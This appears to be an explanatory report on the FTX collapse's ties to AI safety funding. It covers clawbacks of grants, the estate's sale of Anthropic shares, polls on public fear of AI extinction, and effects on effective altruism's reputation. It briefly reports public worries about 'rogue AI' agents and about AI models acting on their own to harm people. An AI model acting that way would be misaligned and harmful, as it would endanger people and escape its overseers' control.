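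The 15 percent may be somewhat low, because some grants under other headings also helped people who worked on AI. For example, the fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The line between AI safety and AI ethics was also unclear. About $6 million went to problems with large language models, including their use to produce misinformation, which many people would call a present harm.

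### Researchers without their money

In November 2022, many recipients wondered whether their next payment would come. Daily Nous warned that philosophy projects on AI were among those at risk. In 2023 the payments news site PYMNTS, citing a Reuters story, reported that Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had dropped out after losing FTX funding. Other academics were trying to give money back.

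Open Philanthropy, the other large donor to which grantees could turn, paused most new longtermist commitments on the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, and said it would raise its standards when it resumed. The fortune of its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had fallen from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year as Meta's share price dropped. Open Philanthropy expected the pause to last only a month or two, and still expected its longtermist work to grow.

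Recipients who had already been paid risked having to return the money. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers what is left of a failed company for its creditors, can try to recover money that the company gave away shortly before it failed. In the United States, the estate can win without showing that the recipient did anything wrong, if it shows that the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of comparable value in return. A charitable grant meets the second condition almost by definition. Several AI groups told Metz anonymously that they feared such a demand, known as a clawback.

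A small charity might have to return grant money it had already spent on salaries. Anthropic, which had received 94 percent of the total, was much safer because FTX had invested in exchange for shares. The company kept the cash, and FTX's estate kept the shares.

### The clawbacks

On 25 October 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial, FTX asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received. FTX's lawyers wanted records of the payments and any related contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The motion did not demand the money back.

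The story soon reached people who followed AI rather than bankruptcy law. *Hard Numbers*, Nover's roundup of AI news for GZERO Media, listed the $6.5 million first and also included Google's agreement to invest $2 billion in Anthropic. It described the center only as a US nonprofit and did not mention that FTX's estate owned part of Anthropic. Readers would have learned that an AI safety group had taken Bankman-Fried's money and might have to return it, but not what the group did.

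The FTX estate sought repayment from charities of every kind. Effective Ventures, the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. GiveWell, which had passed FTX money on to charities working on problems such as malaria, got easier terms. It had received $1.5 million through an intermediary, and the estate asked GiveWell and the intermediary for half each, less costs. In May 2024, GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds so that nobody would pursue the charities.

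That same month FTX sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and Lightcone. The court record, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), classifies the case as fraudulent transfer, the legal term for the kind of payment an estate can recover. The term does not mean that the recipient committed fraud, though a casual reader might think it does.

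The crypto news site Protos reported that FTX wanted back $5 million that FTX claimed had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley. The article opened with the "right-wing fringe groups" that had held events there, and described the owner, Lightcone, as a host of conferences for longtermists, rationalists and effective altruists. Lightcone disputed the sum, saying it had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it on the intended projects before FTX collapsed. It also said that FTX's estate had rejected its settlement offer.

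Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* reports that the Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned its $1.25 million on the grounds that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. But this is weak evidence, because the wiki's own check found no support for the claim in the source it examined.

*The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the deadline for new suits against grantees passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. A letter demanding money did not extend the deadline. Recipients outside the United States could still be at risk under local law, which in New Zealand allows six years.

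In January 2026, more than three years after FTX collapsed, a trust acting for its creditors appealed a ruling that let a former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, direct $650,000 of bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a pandemic research group that had also received Future Fund money. The case had nothing to do with AI, but Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) still identified the charity by its tie to effective altruism.

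### What became of the Anthropic shares

The estate recovered far more money from Anthropic than from any grantee. Sigalos (2024) reported for CNBC, in *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million*, that it agreed in March 2024 to sell most of its shares for that amount. The largest buyer, a company tied to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, bought nearly $500 million worth. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares about two months later for $452 million, according to the crypto site Bitcoinist.

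The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion for shares that had cost $500 million, money that The New York Times had counted as spent on the dangers of AI. The profit of about $836 million was more than six times everything the Future Fund had awarded by June 2022. The estate was selling the shares to repay customers. *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* (McGrath, 2025) reported that the first repayments went out in February 2025.

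As Anthropic grew, the press began reporting new, enormous figures. In October 2026, when investors were discussing a value of $1.5 trillion for the company, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculated its headline figure as 7.84 percent of that value, the share FTX had held by 2024. The article acknowledged that the calculation ignored dilution. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, each existing holder's percentage shrinks, and Anthropic had raised a great deal since 2024.

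Grigera Naón's estimate of about $35 billion is much more plausible. It implies that FTX's old shares had shrunk to 2.5 percent of Anthropic, at the $1.4 trillion valuation expected before the company's stock market debut. One buyer's returns point to a similar figure. The Dubai developer Hussain Sajwani paid $50 million for some of the shares, and after the debut on 19 November Forbes valued Sajwani's whole holding at $1.9 billion, with nearly three-quarters of it from FTX, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* (2026). Those shares had risen about 28-fold, and the same increase on everything the estate sold gives about $38 billion.

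Grigera Naón also wrote that the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, had paid $1.34 billion for its shares, which was roughly what all the buyers paid together. Jane Street's part of the main sale was nearly $100 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* (2024), which drew on the court filing. The $1.34 billion, like Metz's $530 million, was a total for many parties reported as part of a simpler story.

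By then AI safety had become a small part of the coverage. Grigera Naón wrote one sentence about the worries Bankman-Fried and Amodei had shared, and most of the article was about who had made money. Bankman-Fried, interviewed in prison that month, complained that the administrators had sold the shares. Political critics would later use the connection in other ways.

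## Did the public first hear of extinction risk from AI through FTX coverage?

Most people who had heard of extinction risk from AI by the end of 2022 had probably first heard of it outside FTX coverage. In the spring of 2015, more than seven years before FTX collapsed, 44 percent of Americans told a pollster they were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Some readers may well have first learned of the risk from FTX coverage, but it is hard to tell how many, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and news about AI multiplied. The poll does not show whether people had heard of the movement or its donors.

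### Films and famous physicists

Anyone who had seen *The Terminator* (1984) or *The Matrix* (1999) had already encountered the idea of machines turning on humanity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) name both films among the stories that gave the public a way to imagine losing control of AI. They also think the films did some harm by leading audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains. The New Republic's joke about "Matrix-like" dangers depended on readers already knowing the plot.

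Besides seeing films about AI catastrophe, the public had chances to learn that serious people expected something like it to happen. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that Vice later called alarmist, in 2014. That autumn Elon Musk described AI as probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Musk and Hawking were famous far beyond technology circles, and their warnings made headlines around the world.

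An analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI articles in The New York Times found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for its use in healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). Overall coverage of AI rose sharply between 2014 and 2016, according to the review of earlier studies in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). Most of it was positive, and the negative stories dealt with bias and lost jobs as well as loss of control. A few reporters wrote a large part of the coverage. Cade Metz, who later tallied FTX's AI funding for The New York Times, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in one sample.

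These studies relied heavily on The New York Times and similar papers, which many people never read. They can't show what the wider public had absorbed, so polls are better evidence.

### What Americans told pollsters before the collapse

Monmouth University polled 1,005 adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, while 55 percent were not too worried or not worried at all.

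The worry did not depend on following the news. About a third of the sample had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, and 47 percent of that group were worried, compared with 44 percent of those who had heard a lot. Education made a much bigger difference, with 54 percent of people who had not gone beyond high school worried, compared with 28 percent of college graduates. If the idea had been spreading mainly through Bostrom's book and serious journalism, one would expect the opposite pattern.

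Such polls are imperfect evidence of prior exposure because the interviewer supplies the idea. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction can hear the question, find the danger plausible and answer "somewhat worried". YouGov had this problem in April 2023. Only 43 percent of its respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, yet 46 percent were concerned about AI causing it, and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Some of Monmouth's 44 percent presumably first heard of the danger during the telephone call. But even if we make the harsh correction of subtracting 25 points for people who would worry about anything a pollster mentioned, 19 percent remain, which is tens of millions of adults.

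*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), by AI Impacts, a Future Fund grantee, lists later polls. In a 2017 poll of about 2,200 people by the polling company Morning Consult, 50 percent agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31 percent disagreed. In a 2018 survey of 1,535 people by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, 32 percent considered AI a threat to humans and 24 percent did not.

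GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 and published a much lower figure the next year. It asked them to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, then to choose the likely result for humanity from five options. Twelve percent chose "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 22 percent expected the result to be bad on balance.

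The gap between 50 percent and 12 percent comes mostly from wording. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, whereas GovAI's respondents had to pass over four milder answers to choose the worst one. The 12 percent is therefore more convincing, although it also includes people who expected something terrible short of extinction. All of these respondents answered before Bankman-Fried founded FTX.

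### Nineteen days

Monmouth asked 805 adults the same question between 26 and 30 January 2023, 11 weeks after the bankruptcy. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that 55 percent were worried, 11 points more than in 2015, and that the share who were very worried had risen from 16 to 25 percent. The margin of error was 5.7 points in 2023 and at least 3.1 in 2015, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

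Monmouth's polls don't show that FTX caused the rise. Monmouth has no data from the years in between, so the whole increase could have happened before most Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried. The other obvious possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By the time of the poll, 60 percent of Americans had heard of it or of similar products.

People who had heard a lot about AI were again about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. This is some evidence that news coverage didn't cause the worry, but it is weaker evidence about FTX coverage, because someone who had read about rogue AI in an article on a crypto fraud might not have counted it as news about "recent developments" in AI, and would then have told Monmouth they had heard nothing.

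To isolate the effect of FTX, a pollster would have had to ask about AI and extinction shortly before 11 November and again before the end of the month. AI Impacts lists no poll on extinction from those 19 days. The next best method would have been to compare people who had followed the scandal with people who had not, though the two groups would have differed in other ways, such as how much news they read.

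### Seven percent in December 2022

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such risks. The first survey is the closest thing to a measurement from the time of the FTX coverage. The series tracks spontaneous awareness, the share of respondents who name AI unprompted when asked to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". An answer of "robots" or "computers" counts as AI, but "technology" does not.

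The Observatory recruited 300 American adults for each survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For a random sample of 300 people, the 95 percent margin of error on a 7 percent share is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93/300), or about 2.9 percentage points.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | 4–10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 8–16% |
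| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 11–19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 19–29% |
| Autumn 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 29–39% |

The autumn date for the last survey is an inference. The Observatory's post gives no month, but it compares the result with the start of the year and attributes part of the rise to a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media attention.

The first result makes a large effect from FTX coverage unlikely. By December 2022, FTX had been in the headlines for weeks, and ChatGPT had been available for between a day and a month. The 7 percent who named AI include everyone who had picked up the idea from films, Hawking, ChatGPT or FTX. Even if nobody would have named AI in October, the coverage could have added at most 7 points, or about 10 with sampling error. The share has since risen by 27 points, so roughly four-fifths of the 2026 figure came after the scandal had left the front pages.

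There is no survey from before November 2022, so a small effect remains possible. The share might have been 7 percent all along, or it might have risen from 5 percent because of FTX. That two-point rise would represent about five million American adults. An earlier survey of the same size would not have settled the question, because the margin of error on the difference between two such surveys is about four points. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent, the Observatory would have needed to survey about 2,200 people each time.

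The question also measures something narrower than exposure. A reader who learned from Quartz that some rich people feared rogue AI, and thought it silly, would not have listed AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. A reader who took the danger seriously but thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more likely would also have left it out. The 7 percent figure therefore limits how many people FTX coverage could have convinced, but it is weaker evidence of how many read a brief mention and forgot it.

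Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, called the method rough because some participants did not take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves. Otto put more weight on the trend than on any single number. The last two rises, to 24 and 34 percent, are too large to be chance. The rise from 7 to 12 percent is barely large enough to rule out chance, and the rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be noise. Paid online participants are also not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

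In a LessWrong discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory figures, one reader argued that if a quarter of the public puts AI in its top three, the work of raising awareness is nearly done. That seems right about how demanding the question is, and it makes 7 percent less dismal than it sounds.

### What the news covered after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after.

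Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because the total number of articles also grew, the number with such a label rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

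FTX collapsed in the part of the study period before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, when the sites together published only four or five articles a day that mentioned AI. If stories about Bankman-Fried had brought these sites a wave of articles about dangerous AI, it would have shown up then. The researchers could have missed some coverage, because they searched Google for terms such as "AI", which might not find an FTX story with a single clause on the subject. They also left out sites with paywalls, including The New York Times. Still, the FTX explainers seem unlikely to have reached an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's.

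The researchers attribute most of the shift to specific abuses such as fraud, so much of the new alarm had nothing to do with extinction. The share of hand-read sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from about 15 to 29 percent, and some of those sentences may have been about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a similar pattern in Sweden. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most, those about long-term risks increased modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk.

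### The spring of 2023

Extinction risk from AI became a news subject in its own right a few months later. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) describes the letter as one of several events that brought fears about AI, including the end of civilization, into public discussion after ChatGPT.

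YouGov polled 20,810 adults within two weeks, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Critics complained that earlier questions in the poll had primed people by mentioning smarter-than-human AI and profound risks to humanity, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause in AI development, which had mentioned the profound risks, after the one on extinction. It also let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten percent did, and 46 percent were again concerned.

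The second poll also compared AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and AI ranked fifth. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, two-thirds about world war, and just over half about a pandemic or climate change. The ranking helps explain how nearly half the public could express concern about AI when only 12 percent of the Observatory's respondents named it unprompted that month.

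In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included hundreds of researchers and executives, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Readers who came to the subject through the statement learned at once that the people building the technology were worried, which most FTX explainers had left out.

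The center had received at least $6.5 million of FTX money the year before. If Bankman-Fried helped make the idea famous, he may have done so more through organizations he funded than through articles about his downfall, although publishing a one-sentence statement costs little.

How many people agreed depended on who asked and how. AI Impacts lists three polls from that summer that used the center's sentence, with agreement of 55, 59 and 70 percent. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked how likely extinction was and estimated that only 9 percent of Americans considered it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. The pattern by age also differed between polls. In Monmouth's January poll, people over 55 were the most worried, while in YouGov's April poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. Many respondents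 probably had no settled opinion.

### Concern since 2025

Concern about AI ending the human race was 46 percent in April 2023, 37 percent in March 2025, when Bankman-Fried had been in prison for a year and a half, and 43 percent by June, as YouGov (2025) reported. If FTX had badly damaged the idea, one might instead expect concern to be lowest soon after the collapse and to recover as people forgot. There could have been an earlier dip that nobody measured.

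The 2026 figures are higher. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September, after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar result from another poll. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

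| Date | Pollster | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 1,005 adults | Worried AI could threaten human existence | 44% |
| 2018 | GovAI | 2,000 adults | Expect an extremely bad outcome, possibly extinction | 12% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 805 adults | Worried AI could threaten human existence | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concerned AI will end the human race | 46% |
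| June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 citizens | Concerned AI will end the human race | 43% |
| June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Concerned AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Only rows with the same wording are strictly comparable, because more people will agree with "could threaten" than with "is likely". Concern has also grown unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

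The June 2026 figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above AI.

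### A weak message, with or without FTX

Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation for that indifference that does not involve FTX, though one could also argue that the scandal taught people to associate the fear with a swindler. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages, and the person picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

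Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive and ranked it fourth.

The researchers give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. They also pay most attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives, and a lost job or a child attached to a chatbot is easier to connect with than an event that has no precedent.

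The first of these fits the results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better. The third seems more plausible. In any case, the test only ranked the themes against one another, and a message can come last of six and still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to know what would move people to political action, which takes more than belief.

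They did not ask whether respondents had heard of Bankman-Fried, so their results don't rule out that FTX was partly responsible either. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same message about extinction and tell only one group that he had paid for some of the research behind it.

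## How many people connect effective altruism or longtermism with FTX, and do they think worse of it?

Very few people can have connected effective altruism with FTX. In 2025 about one American adult in six recognized the name FTX, but only one or two in a hundred could explain what effective altruism was. Those who knew of both thought worse of the movement, though this doesn't prove that FTX was the reason. Surveys about effective altruism are the nearest evidence available, because nobody appears to have tested whether mentioning Bankman-Fried makes a warning about AI less persuasive.

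### How a scandal spreads

People judge a claim partly by source credibility, which *The continued influence effect and situation models* defines as how willing and able a source seems to provide reliable information. Credibility has a moderate effect. A meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* pooled many experiments and found that credible sources changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than dubious ones. At that size, the average person who hears a message from a credible source ends up more persuaded than about 65 percent of those who hear it from a dubious one.

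Hearing a claim from an unreliable source can also make people believe it less than they did before. This happened in an experiment in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, in which hearing the same claim from a reliable source made people believe it more.

How much a message's source matters depends on what people already know, how firmly they hold their opinions and how long ago they heard the message, which is presumably why first impressions matter. Someone who first learned of rogue AI from an article that described it as one of a fraudster's worries could have come to think it less likely than if they hadn't read the article.

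Bankman-Fried did not invent the case for AI risk, and most people who make it had nothing to do with FTX. The scandal could hurt them only if distrust spread from him to others, which does happen. INSEAD Knowledge describes several scandals at the Swedish insurer Skandia, including one in which top managers' relatives rented apartments at very low prices. Customers began to pull their money out of Skandia's mutual funds, although the company that managed the funds had done nothing wrong. They also punished fund companies that belonged to other, innocent insurers.

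A shared label may be enough to spread distrust from one organization to another. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Myung and Hsu, 2022) reports six studies, some with real donations, in which people who had recently seen a betrayal of trust were less likely to trust a newcomer from the betrayer's group, even if the group existed in name only. The betrayal did not reduce trust in newcomers from outside the group. If that holds outside the laboratory, an organization that called itself effective altruist was at greater risk of losing trust because of FTX than one that did the same research under another name.

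A scandal usually damages other organizations much less than the one responsible. In *Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help* (Yin, Mao and Ke, 2021), 440 Chinese participants, mostly students, read an invented news story about a charity that either was honest or misused donations. They then rated their willingness to donate on a 100-point scale. For the charity in the story, the average was 72 if it was honest and 6 if it was not. For a charity of the participant's own choosing, the average was 76 after the story about the honest charity and 70 after the story about misconduct. This six-point gap may overstate the harm, because reading about an honest charity could have made the comparison group more generous.

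Something similar happened in Britain after a sex scandal at the aid agency Oxfam in 2018. Public confidence in charities fell from 60 to 54 percent, according to Sight Magazine, and the drop mainly affected other aid and development agencies.

Whether people blame the individual or the whole field also matters. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, showed 209 Americans a made-up article about a solar panel company that had lied about its product. Those who had first read that such lies were common in the industry blamed the industry about 0.6 points more on a seven-point scale, while those who had first read that the company was a repeat offender blamed the industry about 0.7 points less. People who blamed the industry more also trusted it less, though what they had read first changed their trust by less than 0.2 points through its effect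 on blame.

By this account, it mattered whether readers saw Bankman-Fried as a crook who happened to be an effective altruist or as a product of the philosophy. The Associated Press headline about his "effective altruism" mindset encouraged the second view.

The closest parallel is probably Climategate, because it also involved people warning the public about a danger. In 2009 someone stole and published emails between climate scientists, and skeptics claimed they revealed misconduct. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the scandal had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists. The loss of trust was mainly among people already inclined to doubt. But *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports no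 meaningful change in trust in environmental scientists. Both findings could be roughly right if the scandal strengthened the doubts of a minority and didn't change most people's views.

All of these effects require people to connect FTX with effective altruism or longtermism. If FTX damaged effective altruism's reputation, the damage should appear among people who know of both, not among those who have heard only of FTX. This prediction is clear enough to check, although people can also pick up a dislike of the movement from a friend, or forget the scandal and keep the bad impression.

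### Who has really heard of effective altruism?

Checking it requires counting the people who know what effective altruism is, which is harder than it sounds. Many people tell pollsters they have heard of something when they haven't. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, on a survey that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2022, suggests that most of them don't want to seem ignorant and assume they have heard a phrase if it sounds familiar, while few are lying outright. "Effective altruism" can easily seem familiar because both words are ordinary English and together they sound like a good thing.

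Rethink Priorities mixes invented terms in with real ones to measure how often people falsely claim to have heard of something. In its Pulse surveys of American adults, 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which does not exist. Anyone who claims to have heard of effective altruism must then say whether they understand it at least roughly and, if so, explain it in their own words, not with a definition pasted from the internet. The stricter of two standards requires a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or one's career, or to someone associated with the movement, while the looser one also accepts vaguer allusions.

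Rethink Priorities accepts references to scandals, so an answer such as "that thing the crypto fraudster believed in" would pass. This means people who know the movement only from the FTX coverage can pass the test. People who have heard the phrase but can't say anything about it fail, so the true number who have heard of effective altruism lies between the verified figure and the claimed one.

| Survey | Respondents | Claimed awareness | Verified awareness |
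|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, Rethink Priorities | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| November 2022, YouGov | 1,000 | 28% | Not tested |
| October 2023, Rethink Priorities | US adults | 16% | About 3%, or 1% on a stricter test |
| October 2023, YouGov | 1,000 | 22% | Not tested |
| July–September 2024, Rethink Priorities | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2%, or under 1% on a stricter test |
| February–April 2025, Rethink Priorities | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2%, or about 1% on a stricter test |

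The first row, from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, is the only one from before FTX collapsed. Verified awareness was about the same 11 months after the collapse as it had been seven months before. The October 2023 estimate of 3 percent has a range of 1.7 to 4.4 percent, so another percent or two of adults could have learned what effective altruism was from the scandal. That would be a few million people, but it could not have been tens of millions. The tests changed over the years, so the lower figures since 2024 don't necessarily mean that people have forgotten.

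YouGov got a very different result when it asked 1,000 citizens in October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, whether they were familiar with effective altruism. Twenty-two percent said yes, which would be more than 50 million adults. But YouGov offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure", and did not ask those who said yes what the phrase meant. Its figure is close to the 16 and 19 percent that Rethink Priorities got before checking such claims, and most of the people who made them failed the check.

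An earlier YouGov survey, *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), gives another reason for doubt. In the week after the bankruptcy, 28 percent of respondents said they were familiar with effective altruism. Eleven months later, after many more news stories about the movement, the figure was 22 percent. The fall is only just larger than sampling error would produce, so it may not be real. But if the question measured what people had learned about effective altruism, the figure should have risen.

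YouGov also found that 81 percent of those familiar with effective altruism approved of it. This is limited evidence of support for the movement, because YouGov had just told them that effective altruism means "using evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good possible", and even someone who had never heard the phrase would have little reason to object to that. Approval of that definition among all respondents rose from 61 percent in November 2022 to 67 percent in October 2023. So the FTX scandal did not put people off the idea of doing good carefully, though the question mentioned neither Bankman-Fried nor AI.

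### A famous scandal and an obscure movement

FTX was much better known than the philosophy of its founder. A week after the bankruptcy, 59 percent of Americans told YouGov that they had heard at least a little about it, and in October 2023, 52 percent had heard about the trial. Opinion of Bankman-Fried got worse in between. The share who viewed him unfavorably rose from 26 to 37 percent, and the share who viewed him favorably fell from 16 to 13 percent. (YouGov's article has the two later figures the wrong way round, but it describes the change as a decline, which makes sense only in this order.)

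Elsey and Moss (2025) reported in *Wave 2 of Pulse* that 16 percent of adults recognized FTX in early 2025, down three points from the previous summer, and 20 percent recognized Bankman-Fried, down two points. Recognition of OpenAI rose seven points over the same period, to 62 percent.

People may remember the story without remembering the names. When YouGov's *Famous Criminal Trials* described the case as Bankman-Fried "being charged with fraud and money laundering", 60 percent said they had heard of it. A description jogs the memory more than a name on a list does, but it also makes it easier for people to claim they remember something they don't. Most of the 20 percent in the Pulse survey probably did recognize the name, because only one or two percent claimed to recognize an invented person.

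The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom both scored about the same as the invented person. All nine explainers quoted MacAskill, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

Longtermism was even less well known. Five percent of adults claimed to have heard of it, fewer than claimed to have heard of Globally Neutral Advocacy. Rethink Priorities did not ask them to explain the term, but if they overclaimed at close to the usual rate, almost none of them had really heard of it. So few Americans seem to know of longtermism that it makes little sense to ask whether the public associates it with fraud.

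The number of people who could have connected effective altruism with FTX was also small. It would be one or two percent of adults even if everyone who understood effective altruism had heard of FTX. Of the 16 percent who recognized FTX, at least seven in eight could not say what effective altruism was, so they had either never learned about it or forgotten it. Many probably read only about lost deposits and celebrity endorsements.

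Bankman-Fried's lawyers seem to have worried about the connection more than these figures justify. Three weeks before the trial, Schwartz (2023) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s lawyers want to screen potential jurors for bias against crypto* that the lawyers also wanted to screen for bias against effective altruism. On the October 2023 estimates, perhaps one to three in 100 Americans could have held an informed bias against it. The proportion in Manhattan would have been higher, because awareness rises with education and income.

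### A lower rating from people who know both

Among the few people who understood effective altruism in 2025, 65 to 70 percent felt at least slightly positive about it and 20 to 28 percent felt negative, depending on the test of understanding. Those who had also heard of FTX liked the movement less. Under the stricter test, they gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not heard of FTX. Under the looser test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5.

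The scale probably has seven points, with 4 as neutral, judging by response labels such as "slightly positive". If so, people who knew of FTX averaged a little above neutral, and the others averaged between "slightly positive" and "positive".

Rethink Priorities compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone's ratings and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was .008 on the stricter measure, meaning that if the two groups felt the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about eight in a thousand surveys.

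The size of the gap is much less certain, because the comparison included only about 56 people (1% of 5,600 respondents). If half of them knew of FTX and individual ratings typically varied by about a point and a half, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.4 points, which would be a mild disappointment for the movement, to about 2 points, which would be a serious loss of reputation.

The gap also doesn't show that FTX made anyone think worse of effective altruism. People who know about both probably follow the news more closely, so they have had more chances to read other criticism of the movement, such as Gebru's. Someone who already disliked effective altruism would have had more reason to remember the scandal. Someone who heard of the movement from a friend who donates to malaria charities might like it and have no interest in crypto. Any of these would produce a gap on its own.

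An earlier result suggests that such differences explain part of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 summary written for the movement's online forum, gives a gap in attitudes of 1.5 standard deviations, with large uncertainty, between people who knew of both and people who knew only of effective altruism. That is roughly four times the usual effect of a dubious source on attitudes in experiments. A real fraud that was front-page news for a year should influence people more than one message in a laboratory, but a gap this large makes it likely that the two groups already differed. The same summary reports that attitudes among everyone aware of effective altruism stayed positive after the collapse and may have improved.

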